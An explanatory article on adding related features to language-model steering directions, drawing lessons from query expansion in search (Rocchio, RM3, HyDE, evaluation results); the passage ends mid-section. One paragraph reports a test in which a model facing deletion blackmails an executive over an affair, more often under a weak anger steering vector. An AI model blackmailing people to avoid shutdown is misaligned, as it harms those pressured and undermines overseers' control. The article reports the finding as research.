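# Adding related features to a steering direction: lessons from query expansion in information retrieval

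## What does it mean to expand a steering direction?

Steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Adding a particular vector to those numbers partway through can make the model more likely to refuse a request, for example, or to flatter. Researchers call that vector a steering direction. Good ones are hard to find, and one idea for improving a mediocre one is to expand it by adding directions for related features. If a direction for anger works only some of the time, adding a little of the direction for frustration might make it work more often, but it might also change the model's behavior in ways nobody wanted. Search engine designers have faced a similar choice since the 1960s, when they began adding related words to people's queries, and their record of gains and failures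 is a useful guide to what may happen in steering.

### Activations and steering

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector that passes through a stack of layers. The values at a given layer are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer takes the vector as input, computes something and adds the result to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Steering can work because a vector added to the stream from outside stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so later layers receive it along with everything the model computed itself.

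The intervention is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering direction, and α is the steering strength, which multiplies v before it is added to h. A positive α should make the behaviour more likely, and a negative α should make it less likely.

The usual way to get v is a difference of means: average the model's activations over examples that show a behaviour, and subtract the average over examples that do not. What the two groups share cancels out, and what remains should be mostly the behaviour. An early version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), used only one pair of prompts, such as "love" and "hate". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used hundreds of pairs, because a single pair gives a noisy vector. Both prompts in a pair contained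 the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the answer that shows its opposite.

In Panickssery and colleagues' tests on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, adding the vector for corrigibility (here, accepting changes that developers want to make) at strength 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. On the same kind of test, adding the vector for sycophancy lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. So v is an estimate, and it can be a poor one. Increasing α doesn't help much either, because larger multipliers degraded the text, which is why they kept to a limited range.

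### Features as steering directions

Another source of directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that researchers train on a model's activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. The encoder does the first half of the work:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

It multiplies the activation h by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The output z has one number for every dictionary entry. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

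ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each entry i of the dictionary is a feature. zᵢ measures how active the feature is on the current token, and dᵢ is its decoder vector, the direction it contributes to the sum. Training typically penalises both the gap between h and ĥ and the total activity in z, so the SAE has to reconstruct the activation accurately from few features. For one 8-billion-parameter model, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides dictionaries of roughly 64,000 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, with at most 50 or 100 features active at a time.

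People usually learn what a feature represents by looking at the text on which it is most active. If a feature is most active on furious letters and shouting matches, they label it "anger". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) showed that many features of a small model can be interpreted this way, while its individual neurons often respond to unrelated things.

Since dᵢ is a vector in the same space as h, it can serve directly as v. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, a model given an English prompt began mixing Chinese into its answer. A Chinese-language feature was highly active on the response, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. Steering strength matters here too. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes steering a model with a feature for hair. At low strength nothing happened, at a middle strength the model wrote a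 coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, and at high strength it kept repeating the word "hair".

The same paper found that a feature can be active on a concept without pushing the model toward it, which will matter for neighbours. For example, steering with a feature that responds to the word "primary" did nothing at first and then produced a string of "school school school", as though "primary" had been the previous word. In the paper's samples, the features that respond strongly to a concept in the input were rarely the ones that promote it in the output. A feature labelled "anger" may therefore detect anger but be useless for producing it.

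### Feature splitting

There is no single correct dictionary size, and features change as the dictionary grows. A standard example, which appears in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), is base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A small SAE has one feature for base64 text, while a larger SAE has separate features for the digits, the letters and the ASCII characters in it. This division of one broad concept among several narrower features is called feature splitting, and the broad feature may disappear in the process. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for question marks, periods and commas, leaving no feature for punctuation in general.

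*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example from an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, where one feature was active on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L". A classifier that used two features recognised L-words much better than a classifier that used one.

Suppose an SAE has split anger into separate features for angry complaints, threats and sarcasm. Someone who finds the complaints feature, labels it "anger" and steers with it gets perhaps a third of the effect they wanted. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) contains the algebra for a simple case, in which several features share one concept and each alone shows only a fraction of the effect that a single undivided feature would have. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature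 Selection*, give splitting as their main reason for adding neighbouring features. Most SAE steering methods score features by how differently they behave on positive and negative examples and keep the top scorers, but a feature that captures only part of the right concept can score low and still steer well.

A difference of means is computed without an SAE, so feature splitting cannot damage it in this way. Its gaps come from the examples. If every angry example is a shouting match, the average will contain a lot of shouting and little of the cold, polite anger of a solicitor's letter. More varied examples, when available, would be the obvious fix.

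Chanin and colleagues describe a further complication, which they call absorption. One SAE feature looked like a detector for words that start with S, but it did not activate on the word "short". A narrower feature for "short" activated instead, and its decoder vector also contained the "starts with S" information. This let the SAE use one active feature instead of two. In their toy version of the problem, the broad feature's decoder vector remained accurate, and only its encoder missed such cases. Absorption therefore probably does little harm to steering with the broad feature, because steering uses the decoder vector, but it can mislead someone who picks features by how often they are active. Adding the narrow feature as a neighbour would contribute some "starts with S", but also the meaning of "short".

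It is also unclear how much splitting reveals about the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A dictionary of 1,000 random entries scored better on the SAE's training objective than the best dictionary of two, so the objective can favor splitting even when the data contains no finer features. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a binary attribute spread over at least ten features, each active on its own small set of prompts with no discernible meaning. Finding several anger-like features is therefore weak evidence that the model itself represents several kinds of anger.

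### Adding neighbours to the seed

The steering direction before anyone adds to it is the seed direction. (It can also be a set of features, with their decoder vectors added up.) A neighbour is a feature that some stated measure judges to be related to the seed. The expanded direction is the seed plus weighted neighbours:

v_expanded = s + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …

where s is the seed, each n is a neighbour's decoder vector and each w is its weight.

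The most common measure of relatedness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. For example, in two dimensions, the seed s = (1, 0) and a neighbour n = (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their cosine is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. A vector at a right angle to the seed, such as (0, 1), has cosine 0, and the opposite vector (−1, 0) has cosine −1. Length doesn't affect the cosine, so (8, 6) also has cosine 0.8 with the seed.

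Adding the neighbour with weight 0.5 gives the expanded direction (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.4, 0.3). The part along the seed grows from 1 to 1.4, which is the same as steering with the plain seed at 1.4 times the strength. Only the new part, 0.3, could supply something the seed was missing or bring in something unwanted, and we can't tell which from the arithmetic. A fair test has to include the seed at higher strengths, because otherwise an expanded direction may win just by being stronger.

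A seed direction for "expresses anger" might have frustration, profanity and sadness as candidate neighbours. Liu and colleagues found similar neighbours in Gemma 2 2B. They started from a feature described as "expressions of strong frustration or anger", and their method gave it two neighbours, one for profanity and strong negative emotions (cosine 0.201) and one for strong negative reactions to people or ideas (cosine 0.192). The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.2 shows that the features are related. But a vector of length 1 with cosine 0.2 to the seed has a component of length 0.98 at right angles to it, so nearly everything the profanity feature adds is new.

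Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of emotion vectors in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. When they sorted the vectors into ten groups, anger was grouped with hostility and frustration, while sadness was in a different group with grief and melancholy. But anger and sadness are both at the negative end of the main axis, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, so a loose enough measure of relatedness could add sadness to an anger direction. The seed direction already partly includes profanity, since a common swear word was among the five tokens that the "angry" vector promoted most.

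The seed might make a model angry when a prompt contains an insult but leave it polite when writing to a landlord who has failed three times to fix the heating. Control would improve if adding some frustration made that letter angry too, while the prose stayed fluent and the model swore no more and sounded no sadder than under the seed alone. The on-target effect, which is the change in the behaviour that steering was meant to change, would be larger, and the side effects, which are changes in anything else, would not grow. Drift would be a shift toward an unintended concept because of what was added. For example, the model might swear while congratulating a friend if too much profanity were added, or write the landlord a resigned letter instead of an angry one if too much sadness were added.

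An expanded direction has to be compared with the seed alone, because the seed has side effects of its own. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their "angry" vector, with no neighbours added, made Claude's answers harsher. They also tried it in a test where the model faces deletion and learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive most often when the vector was added at a low strength, around 2.5% of the typical size of the activations, and less often at higher strengths. At 10%, it could act so angrily that it told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

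A search query is an incomplete statement of a need, much as a seed direction is an incomplete estimate of a behaviour. For someone who types "car won't start", the most useful page may discuss flat batteries without ever using that phrase. A search engine that adds "battery" to the query may find that page, but if it gives the word too much weight, the results fill up with pages about phones and torches. The proposed fix is to add related terms to the query, or related features to the direction.

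## How does query expansion rewrite a search query?

The person who typed "car won't start" missed the best page because its author used different words. Search researchers call this vocabulary mismatch. *Lecture 7* of a Cambridge course on information retrieval (Cummins, 2017) gives the example query "plane fuel". Its meaning is fairly clear, but a search for those exact words misses documents that say "aircraft", "airplane" or "jet" instead of "plane".

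Mismatch is common because people rarely choose the same word for the same thing. The 1987 paper *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* found wide variation in how people spontaneously name things in five areas of computer use. For computer commands, two people produced the same word only 7% to 18% of the time. Someone who wants to get rid of a file might think of "remove", "delete", "erase" or "kill". Queries are also short, which leaves few chances for a match. Web searches average about 2.4 words, according to *Query Expansion Techniques for Information Retrieval* (Azad and Deepak, 2017). The same paper notes that one word can have several meanings, as "mouse" does. Adding words to a query helps with mismatch but can make ambiguity worse.

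### Queries and documents as vectors

A keyword search engine can treat a query as a vector with one entry for every word in its vocabulary. The entry is the word's weight, and nearly all the weights are zero. A document gets a vector of the same kind. Salton and Buckley (1990), in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, score a document by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results:

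score(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₜdₜ

A word contributes to the score only if it has nonzero weight in both vectors, so a document that shares no words with the query scores zero, however relevant it is. Real search engines give more weight to words that are frequent in a document and less to words that are common across all documents. The examples below give every word present a weight of 1.

Suppose someone types "jaguar speed" to find out how fast the animal runs, and the first search returns three documents. One contains the words jaguar, car and engine, another contains jaguar, speed and car, and the last contains jaguar, speed and cat. If a document scores one point for each query word it contains, the first scores 1 and the other two tie at 2, so the page about the cat doesn't rank above the second document.

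### Rocchio's rule

Maron and Kuhns suggested adding related terms to queries in 1960, for a mechanised library. A few years later, Rocchio turned the idea into a formula. He started with the ideal case, where every relevant document is already known. A good query should then give relevant documents a much higher average score than the rest. A group's average score equals the query's score against the group's average vector, so the gap between the two averages is the query's score against (mean of relevant documents − mean of non-relevant documents). For a query vector of fixed length, the gap is largest when the query points in the direction of that difference. The ideal query is therefore a difference of means, which is also how many steering directions are calculated.

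Nobody has the full set of relevant documents before a search, of course. So the practical rule starts from what the user typed and corrects it with whatever documents are to hand:

q′ = αq + β(mean of relevant documents) − γ(mean of non-relevant documents)

Here q is the original query and q′ is the new one. The number α sets how much the user's words count. The β term adds weight to words in the relevant documents, including words the user never typed, and the γ term subtracts weight from words in the non-relevant ones. The engine then runs a second search with q′.

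Salton and Buckley describe this as moving the query. In their two-word example, the query "retrieval of information" has weight 0.7 on "retrieval" and 0.3 on "information". The user approves a document on information science with weights 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging the two vectors gives a new query of (0.45, 0.55), which is much closer to the approved document, so similar documents will rank higher.

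The "jaguar speed" example uses α = 1 and β = 0.75, which *Revisiting Feedback Models for HyDE* (Jedidi and Lin, 2025) uses as the default values from the literature. Here γ is 0 and all three documents count as relevant. "Jaguar" appears in all three, so its mean weight is 1 and its new weight is 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75. "Speed" appears in two of the three and gets 1 + 0.75 × ⅔ = 1.5. The new words start from zero, so "car" gets 0.75 × ⅔ = 0.5, and "engine" and "cat" each get 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.25.

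| Document | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| jaguar, car, engine | 1 | 2.5 |
| jaguar, speed, car | 2 | 3.75 |
| jaguar, speed, cat | 2 | 3.5 |

The car page now ranks higher because "car" appeared in two feedback documents and "cat" in only one. Nothing in the original query favoured cars, and the document that broke the tie did not mention speed.

Engines usually trim the list of new words too. Jedidi and Lin use a procedure from the research toolkit Anserini that keeps only words found in less than 10% of the collection, ranks them by their frequency in the feedback documents and takes the top ones (up to 128 in their tests). Trimming removes a lot of noise, but it also favours the meaning most common in the feedback documents. If the engine added only one word to the jaguar query, that word would be "car", and the car page's lead would grow from 0.25 to 0.5.

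### RM3: the same idea with probabilities

The other standard method, RM3, treats a query as a set of word probabilities that add up to 1. Abdul-Jaleel, Allan and colleagues (2004), in *UMass at TREC 2004*, first build a relevance model, which is an average of the word probabilities in the top documents. Each document counts in proportion to how probable the original query is under that document's own word probabilities. Used alone, this model throws away what the user typed, so they mix the query back in:

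P′(w) = λP(w | query) + (1 − λ)P(w | feedback)

The new probability of a word w is a compromise between its share of the query and its share of the feedback documents. (Abdul-Jaleel and colleagues put λ on the feedback part. Many later papers put it on the query, as here.)

On the jaguar documents, this method gives a different result from Rocchio's rule. The query gives "jaguar" and "speed" a probability of ½ each. The document about engines doesn't contain "speed", so in the simplest version the query has zero probability under that document, which drops out. The other two documents count equally, so the relevance model gives "jaguar" and "speed" ⅓ each and "car" and "cat" ⅙ each. With λ = 0.5, the final probabilities are about 0.42 for each original word and 0.08 for each new one, so "car" and "cat" remain tied.

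Real systems give a missing word a small probability instead of zero, so the engine page would get a little weight and "car" would probably move slightly ahead again. Documents that match only half the query still have less influence under RM3 than in Rocchio's plain average.

### Where the new words come from

Both formulas need feedback documents. *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs* (Jedidi, 2026) distinguishes the feedback source (where the text comes from) from the feedback model (the formula that uses it). The distinction is useful because changing the source can reverse the result even when the formula stays the same. Some older sources supply words directly instead of documents.

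Query expansion can take related words from a thesaurus, but some will belong to the wrong sense of the query. WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words by meaning, lists "velocity" under "speed", but it also lists "amphetamine", because speed is a slang name for the drug. A two-word query gives software little context for choosing between the senses. Specialist vocabularies have this problem less often. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Query Expansion in the Age of Pre-trained and Large Language Models*, give the example of mapping "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction" in medicine. Azad and Deepak add that hand-built resources need constant updating and usually leave out proper nouns, so a thesaurus may well list an animal but not the carmaker named after it.

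A search engine can use word co-occurrence to find related words without a human editor. It represents each word by the documents it appears in and measures the cosine between words. In the three jaguar documents, "jaguar" is closer to "car" (0.82) than to "cat" (0.58), so expanding from "jaguar" alone would add "car" first. Expanding from "speed" alone would add "cat" first, because "speed" is closer to "cat" (0.71) than to "car" (0.50). Some methods compare candidates with the whole query instead. Summed over both query words, the similarities are almost equal, at 1.32 for "car" and 1.28 for "cat". The associations depend heavily on the collection. A motoring magazine's archive would link "jaguar" to engines, and a zoo's would link it to prey. Because the associations are calculated from the whole collection, the link between two words stays the same whatever else the user typed.

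In the original form of relevance feedback, the user supplies the judged documents by looking at the first results and marking the good ones. Suppose the user marks the cat page as relevant and the other two as non-relevant. With β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25, one of the settings Salton and Buckley tested, "cat" gets a weight of 0.75 and "car" gets −0.25. The cat page now outscores the car page by 3.875 to 2.875, so the user's judgments have reversed the earlier ranking of the same three documents. (Many systems replace negative weights with zero, which narrows the gap but doesn't change the order.) The drawback is that someone has to read the results and mark them. Salton and Buckley wrote in 1990 that, apart from some special-purpose applications, no one had used relevance feedback on a large scale in a working search system.

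In pseudo-relevance feedback, the engine doesn't ask the user for judgments. It assumes that the top few results are relevant and feeds them into the formula, usually with γ = 0 because nobody has marked any documents as irrelevant. The table above shows this case. Unlike a thesaurus, the top results reflect the whole query, but any errors in the first search carry over into the expanded query. Large search engines can also use their logs in place of judgments, since the logs show which words people add when they retype a query and what they click on afterwards.

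Language models have added two more options. In one, the model judges the search results instead of the user. Jedidi had a model grade the top ten results from 0 to 3 and kept only those with the highest grade. In the other, the model writes the feedback itself. In HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), a model writes passages that would answer the query, and the system treats them as if the search had found them. For "jaguar speed", the model might write a paragraph about how fast jaguars run and how they hunt, which would add "cat", "sprint" and "prey" to the query even if the first search had returned only cars. However, Rathee, V and colleagues (2025) warn in *Test-time Corpus Feedback* that generated expansions may contain plausible but irrelevant terms.

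Jedidi compared several of these sources on 13 search datasets, using the same keyword engine and Rocchio's rule for each. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first 20 results. The average score was 36.5 with no expansion, 37.3 with unjudged top results, 43.0 with results graded by a model, and 44.5 with passages written by a model. Combining graded documents with written passages gave 45.2.

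So most of the improvement came from checking the documents or replacing them. Written passages did better than graded documents partly because there were more of them. A poor first search may find only one good document, while a model can always write eight passages. When Jedidi allowed only as many written passages as there were documents with good grades, the written passages' average fell to 43.8.

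### Expansion with whole embeddings

Many newer search systems use dense retrieval instead of matching words. A neural network turns the query and each passage into an embedding, a vector of typically several hundred numbers or more, and the engine looks for the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. "Plane" and "aircraft" get similar embeddings, so vocabulary mismatch is less of a problem. But a two-word query is still vague, and feedback can add to it.

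No entry in an embedding stands for a word, so there are no separate terms to add. Li, Mourad and colleagues (2021), in *Pseudo Relevance Feedback with Deep Language Models and Dense Retrievers*, add whole passages instead. Their simpler method averages the query embedding q with the embeddings p₁ to pₖ of the top k passages:

q′ = (q + p₁ + … + pₖ) / (k + 1)

Their other method is Rocchio's rule without the negative term:

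q′ = αq + β(mean of p₁ … pₖ)

Both methods produce a point in the embedding space rather than a new query in words, and the engine searches around that point. The update takes almost no computation because the passage embeddings are already in the index.

In the plain average, the original query's share of the sum shrinks as k grows, from a quarter with three passages to an eleventh with ten. In the Rocchio version, α and β stay fixed for any k.

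*Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced HyDE as a method for dense retrieval that needs no training examples of queries matched to relevant documents. Without such examples, a network has difficulty learning that a short question and a long answer belong together, but it can learn from unlabelled text that two passages are alike. HyDE therefore turns the question into a passage. It gives a language model the query with an instruction such as "write a paragraph that answers the question", samples several answers, embeds each one and averages these embeddings with the embedding of the query. The search engine then returns the real passages whose embeddings are closest to the average.

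Gao and colleagues accept that the generated passages may contain false statements, since searchers see only the real documents. They also expect many of the errors to be lost in the embedding, which is too compressed to keep every detail. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) takes a more cautious approach. It has a language model pick out relevant documents from the results of a real first search, then uses their embeddings to update the query.

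The averaging also assumes that the query is unambiguous, as Gao and colleagues state. "Jaguar speed" is ambiguous. Suppose half the generated passages describe the animal, with embedding (1, 0), and half describe the car, with embedding (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with each. A passage that mixes both subjects would match this new query better than a good passage about either one.

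The same two formulas also work on embeddings from large language models. *LLM-VPRF* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) applied them to retrievers built on Llama 2 and Llama 3, whose embeddings come from the models' own activations. Search engineers and people who steer models are then adding vectors in much the same kind of space. If we replace the query with a seed direction and the passages with neighbouring features, αq + β(mean of p₁ … pₖ) becomes an expanded direction in which every neighbour has the same weight. One difference is that doubling a steering direction doubles the change it makes to the model's activations, whereas doubling the whole query vector leaves the ranking unchanged.

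Some dense methods do not average everything together. Yu, Xiong and Callan (2021), in *Improving Query Representations for Dense Retrieval with Pseudo Relevance Feedback*, trained a network to produce a better query embedding from the query and the top documents together. The network learned from relevance labels which parts of the documents to ignore. *Pseudo-Relevance Feedback for Multiple Representation Dense Retrieval* (2021) uses a search engine that keeps a separate embedding for each token. The method clusters the embeddings from the top passages, picks representatives that help distinguish passages, and adds those to the query as extra vectors. This resembles choosing individual features as neighbours, except that the added vectors stay separate, while steering sums the features into one vector.

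Mistakes are harder to remove from a sum of vectors than from a list of keywords. An engineer who sees "engine" in an expanded keyword query can delete it without changing the other words. But neither the embedding of a passage about jaguar cars nor a feature's decoder vector has an entry for engines that could be set to zero.

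## How often does query expansion help, and when does it hurt?

Query expansion raises the average score in many published tests, but in tests with per-query results, some queries nearly always get worse. Whether expansion helps more than it hurts depends mainly on whether anyone checked the added material and how good the search engine was to begin with.

### How researchers score a search

Most of the older results use average precision. For one query, each relevant document in the ranked list gets a score equal to the precision at that point, which is the share of documents so far that are relevant. Relevant documents that the search missed score zero. Average precision is the mean of these scores over all the relevant documents in the collection.

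Suppose a collection has three relevant documents, and a search returns two of them, at ranks 1 and 4. Precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, and the missing document counts as 0, so the average precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. Now suppose query expansion brings in the missing document at rank 6 but pushes the first one down to rank 2. The relevant documents are now at ranks 2, 4 and 6, and precision is 0.5 at each of them. The average precision is still 0.5, because moving the first document down one place cancels the gain from finding the third.

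Newer studies often report nDCG@10, which covers only the first ten results. It adds up the relevance of those results, giving less weight to those further down the list, and divides the sum by the total for a perfect ordering. Another common measure, Recall@100, is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first 100 results. All three measures run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

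### Averages and individual queries

Suppose 100 queries each start with an average precision of 0.20. Expansion raises 40 of them by 0.10, lowers 50 by 0.03 and leaves 10 unchanged. The gains add up to 4.0 and the losses to 1.5, so the mean rises by 2.5 / 100 = 0.025. A paper could accurately report this as a 12.5% improvement even though expansion made half the queries worse.

The robustness index counts queries instead of adding up their scores:

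robustness index = (queries improved − queries worsened) / all queries

The index is 1 if every query improves and −1 if every query gets worse. In this example it is (40 − 50) / 100 = −0.10. It ignores the size of each change, so a query that loses 0.001 counts as much as one that loses everything. It is therefore best to report the index alongside the mean. Someone comparing an expanded steering direction with its seed could count prompts in the same way.

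In practice, query expansion can help fewer than half of queries. Azad and Deepak cite an experiment by Hersh and colleagues in which adding synonyms from a medical thesaurus improved only 38.6% of queries. Adding terms from higher or lower in the thesaurus's hierarchy improved at most 29.7%.

### Expansion from a thesaurus

Much of the early evidence comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives research groups the same documents and topics to search, and human assessors judge the results. In *On Expanding Query Vectors with Lexically Related Words*, Voorhees describes a test at the second TREC of expanding queries with related words from WordNet. At the first TREC, software had picked the synonyms, which helped some queries and hurt others. She concluded that the software needed better ways to find the important concepts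 and the right sense of each word. For the second TREC, she read the topics and picked the WordNet entries by hand, so her results are an upper limit on what an automatic version could achieve.

The procedure added about 17 words to each query, 13 of them new, at half the weight of the original words. Over 50 topics, mean average precision was 0.3408 without expansion and 0.3397 with it. The first 100 results contained an average of 46.9 relevant documents either way. When Voorhees followed longer chains of related words or gave the added words more weight, the results for individual queries changed more and overall performance fell.

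Results for a few queries changed a lot even when the added terms were chosen carefully. One topic was worldwide investment in biotechnology. WordNet had entries for investment and capital but none for biotechnology, so the expanded query emphasized money, and the number of relevant documents in the first 100 results fell from 52 to 33.

Voorhees thought the topics themselves were the most likely reason for the flat average. TREC topics at the time were long descriptions with lists of key concepts, so they already contained most of the useful words. In further work published in 1994, she found that WordNet expansion helped short, incomplete queries. Azad and Deepak similarly conclude that hand-built resources in general help badly worded queries much more than well-worded ones.

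### Feedback with and without judgments

Relevance feedback, in which a person has judged the documents, has a much better record. Buckley, Allan and Salton, in *Automatic Routing and Ad-hoc Retrieval Using SMART*, tested it on TREC's routing task, which resembles a news alert. Each of 50 standing queries came with older documents that assessors had already judged, and the engine then had to search a new set. The researchers used Rocchio's rule and varied how much it added:

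| What feedback changed | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.287 |
| Weights of the original words only | 0.309 |
| Weights, plus 20 words and 10 phrases | 0.335 |
| Weights, plus 300 words and 50 phrases | 0.395 |

The largest expansion improved the score by 38%, but that setting also doubled the weight on relevant documents, so the extra words may not account for all of the improvement. Buckley, Salton and Allan (1994), in *The Effect of Adding Relevance Information in a Relevance Feedback Environment*, then found that effectiveness rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of added terms, so going from 30 added terms to 300 helps about as much as going from 3 to 30. They found the same relationship for the number of known relevant documents.

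The best settings varied widely between queries. Buckley and colleagues found that the best number of single words to add was zero for a handful of their 50 queries and 500, the most they tried, for more than 20. They had judged documents to draw on, and a single setting that added many terms to every query gave an average precision of 0.395. Using the best settings for each query raised this only to 0.409, and finding those settings took 158 test runs.

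Pseudo-relevance feedback, also called blind feedback, has helped less reliably. *Query Expansion/Reduction and its Impact on Retrieval Effectiveness* (Lu and Keefer) notes that studies on TREC data generally supported query expansion, whereas earlier studies on smaller collections were inconclusive. *Automatic Query expansion using SMART* reports gains of 7% to 25% across Cornell's experiments at the third TREC, which added 300 to 530 terms to every query. The terms came from judged documents in the routing task and from unjudged top results in ordinary searches. But *Automatic Feedback Using Past Queries* (Fitzpatrick and Dent) reports only small improvements from unjudged top documents, and describes this as consistent with past studies.

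Checking also helps on newer datasets. In Jedidi's comparison, the gain from feedback was about eight times as large when a language model graded the results first.

Unjudged feedback also tends to improve the lower part of the ranking more than the top. *Generated Query Expansion Still Helps Strong Sparse Retrieval* (Barron, Trotter and colleagues, 2026) compared RM3 with BM25, the standard formula for keyword search, on three scientific collections. RM3 raised Recall@100 on all three, with the largest gain on the medical collection NFCorpus, from 0.246 to 0.323. nDCG@10 also rose on NFCorpus, from 0.323 to 0.347, but it hardly changed on SciDocs, a collection of scientific papers, and fell from 0.570 to 0.564 on TREC-COVID, a collection about the pandemic. A researcher who needs every relevant paper would probably want RM3 on all three collections, but someone who reads only the first page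 of results would have little reason to use it on SciDocs or TREC-COVID.

### Weak retrievers gain and strong ones often lose

Most of these experiments used simple keyword engines. Neural networks have since made retrievers (the models that find or rank documents) much better, and these stronger retrievers often gain less from expansion. In *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?*, Weller, Lo and colleagues (2023) tested 24 retrievers on 12 datasets with 11 expansion techniques. Three expanded the query, two expanded the documents, and six did both. GPT-3.5 wrote the expansions, and each retriever reordered the first 100 documents from a keyword search.

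Retrievers that scored higher without expansion gained less from it, and the best ones generally scored lower with it. The table shows nDCG@10 (out of 100) before and after expansion with HyDE's generated passages. DPR is the weakest of the three retrievers on most datasets, and MonoT5-3B is usually the strongest.

| Dataset | DPR | Contriever (fine-tuned) | MonoT5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 web questions | 38.4 → 57.2 | 62.3 → 71.6 | 71.7 → 67.7 |
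| FiQA (finance) | 14.4 → 18.0 | 29.6 → 29.3 | 45.9 → 31.2 |
| GooAQ (technical questions) | 42.5 → 45.6 | 71.0 → 74.8 | 80.2 → 70.2 |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 68.4 → 53.0 | 86.7 → 72.9 | 83.9 → 75.7 |
| ArguAna (counterarguments) | 34.9 → 30.4 | 48.8 → 43.4 | 42.4 → 58.2 |

Weller and colleagues read 30 of the cases where expansion failed and blamed nearly all of them on irrelevant terms in the expansions. A strong retriever has less room to improve, which would explain smaller gains but not losses. Model size doesn't explain the losses either, because the small and large E5 retrievers started with similar scores and lost similar amounts.

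The last two rows of the table don't fit the pattern. On Quora, every retriever lost points. On ArguAna, MonoT5-3B gained 15.8 points. ArguAna's queries are whole arguments, averaging 197 words, and the expansions usually shortened them to something closer to what the retrievers had seen in training. Low scores didn't guarantee a gain either, since BM25 scored only 51.2 on the TREC 2019 questions and still lost 4 points when a language model added terms from the top documents.

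So it is reasonable to expand queries for weak retrievers and not for strong ones by default, but telling how strong a retriever is on a new collection requires relevance judgments. If steering follows the same pattern, adding neighbouring features would help most when the seed direction is poor, and identifying poor seeds would require a similar test.

### Results from 2026

Sun (2026), in *Query Expansion Is More Than Generation*, repeated the comparison with BGE-large, a strong dense retriever. Sun had a language model write four kinds of expansion and first added each kind to the query the way its inventors had proposed. The expanded queries did worse than the originals in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the four exceptions were all on TREC web questions. Across 14 varied datasets, average nDCG@10 fell from 0.539 to between 0.482 and 0.511, depending on the kind of expansion.

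Sun then kept the text of the expansions the same but gave them a fixed 15% share of the query vector, and the expanded queries beat the unexpanded ones in all 20 comparisons. So at least part of the damage to strong retrievers comes from how the system mixes in the new text. Weller and colleagues had tried putting the expansion before the query, after it and in place of it, and found little difference, but none of those placements controls how far the expansion can move the query vector.

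Barron and colleagues found gains with a strong retriever too. They used SPLADE-v3, a neural network that turns a query into a weighted list of words and already adds related ones. They had a language model write four kinds of expansion and gave the original query 50% or 65% of the weight. Average nDCG@10 rose in all 12 combinations of expansion and collection, significantly in 11 of them. The best kind of expansion for each collection raised the score by 4.8% on NFCorpus, 8.9% on TREC-COVID and 9.5% on SciDocs.

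They also tried expanding queries with related concepts. Software extracted phrases from each collection, linked them as broader, sibling or related concepts using similarity, co-occurrence and other signals, and added up to 12 linked concepts to each query. The average changed by +0.0013, −0.0126 and +0.0006 on the three collections, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Adding the same number of random concepts did slightly less harm on average than adding the related ones. This experiment is probably the closest of the group to adding neighbouring features by similarity. Its result is discouraging, although the cause may be how the software built or used the links.

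Both papers report how many queries improved and how many worsened, so we can calculate the robustness index. Sun's counts come from a version that uses the first eight queries of each dataset, without judgments, to set the expansion's share.

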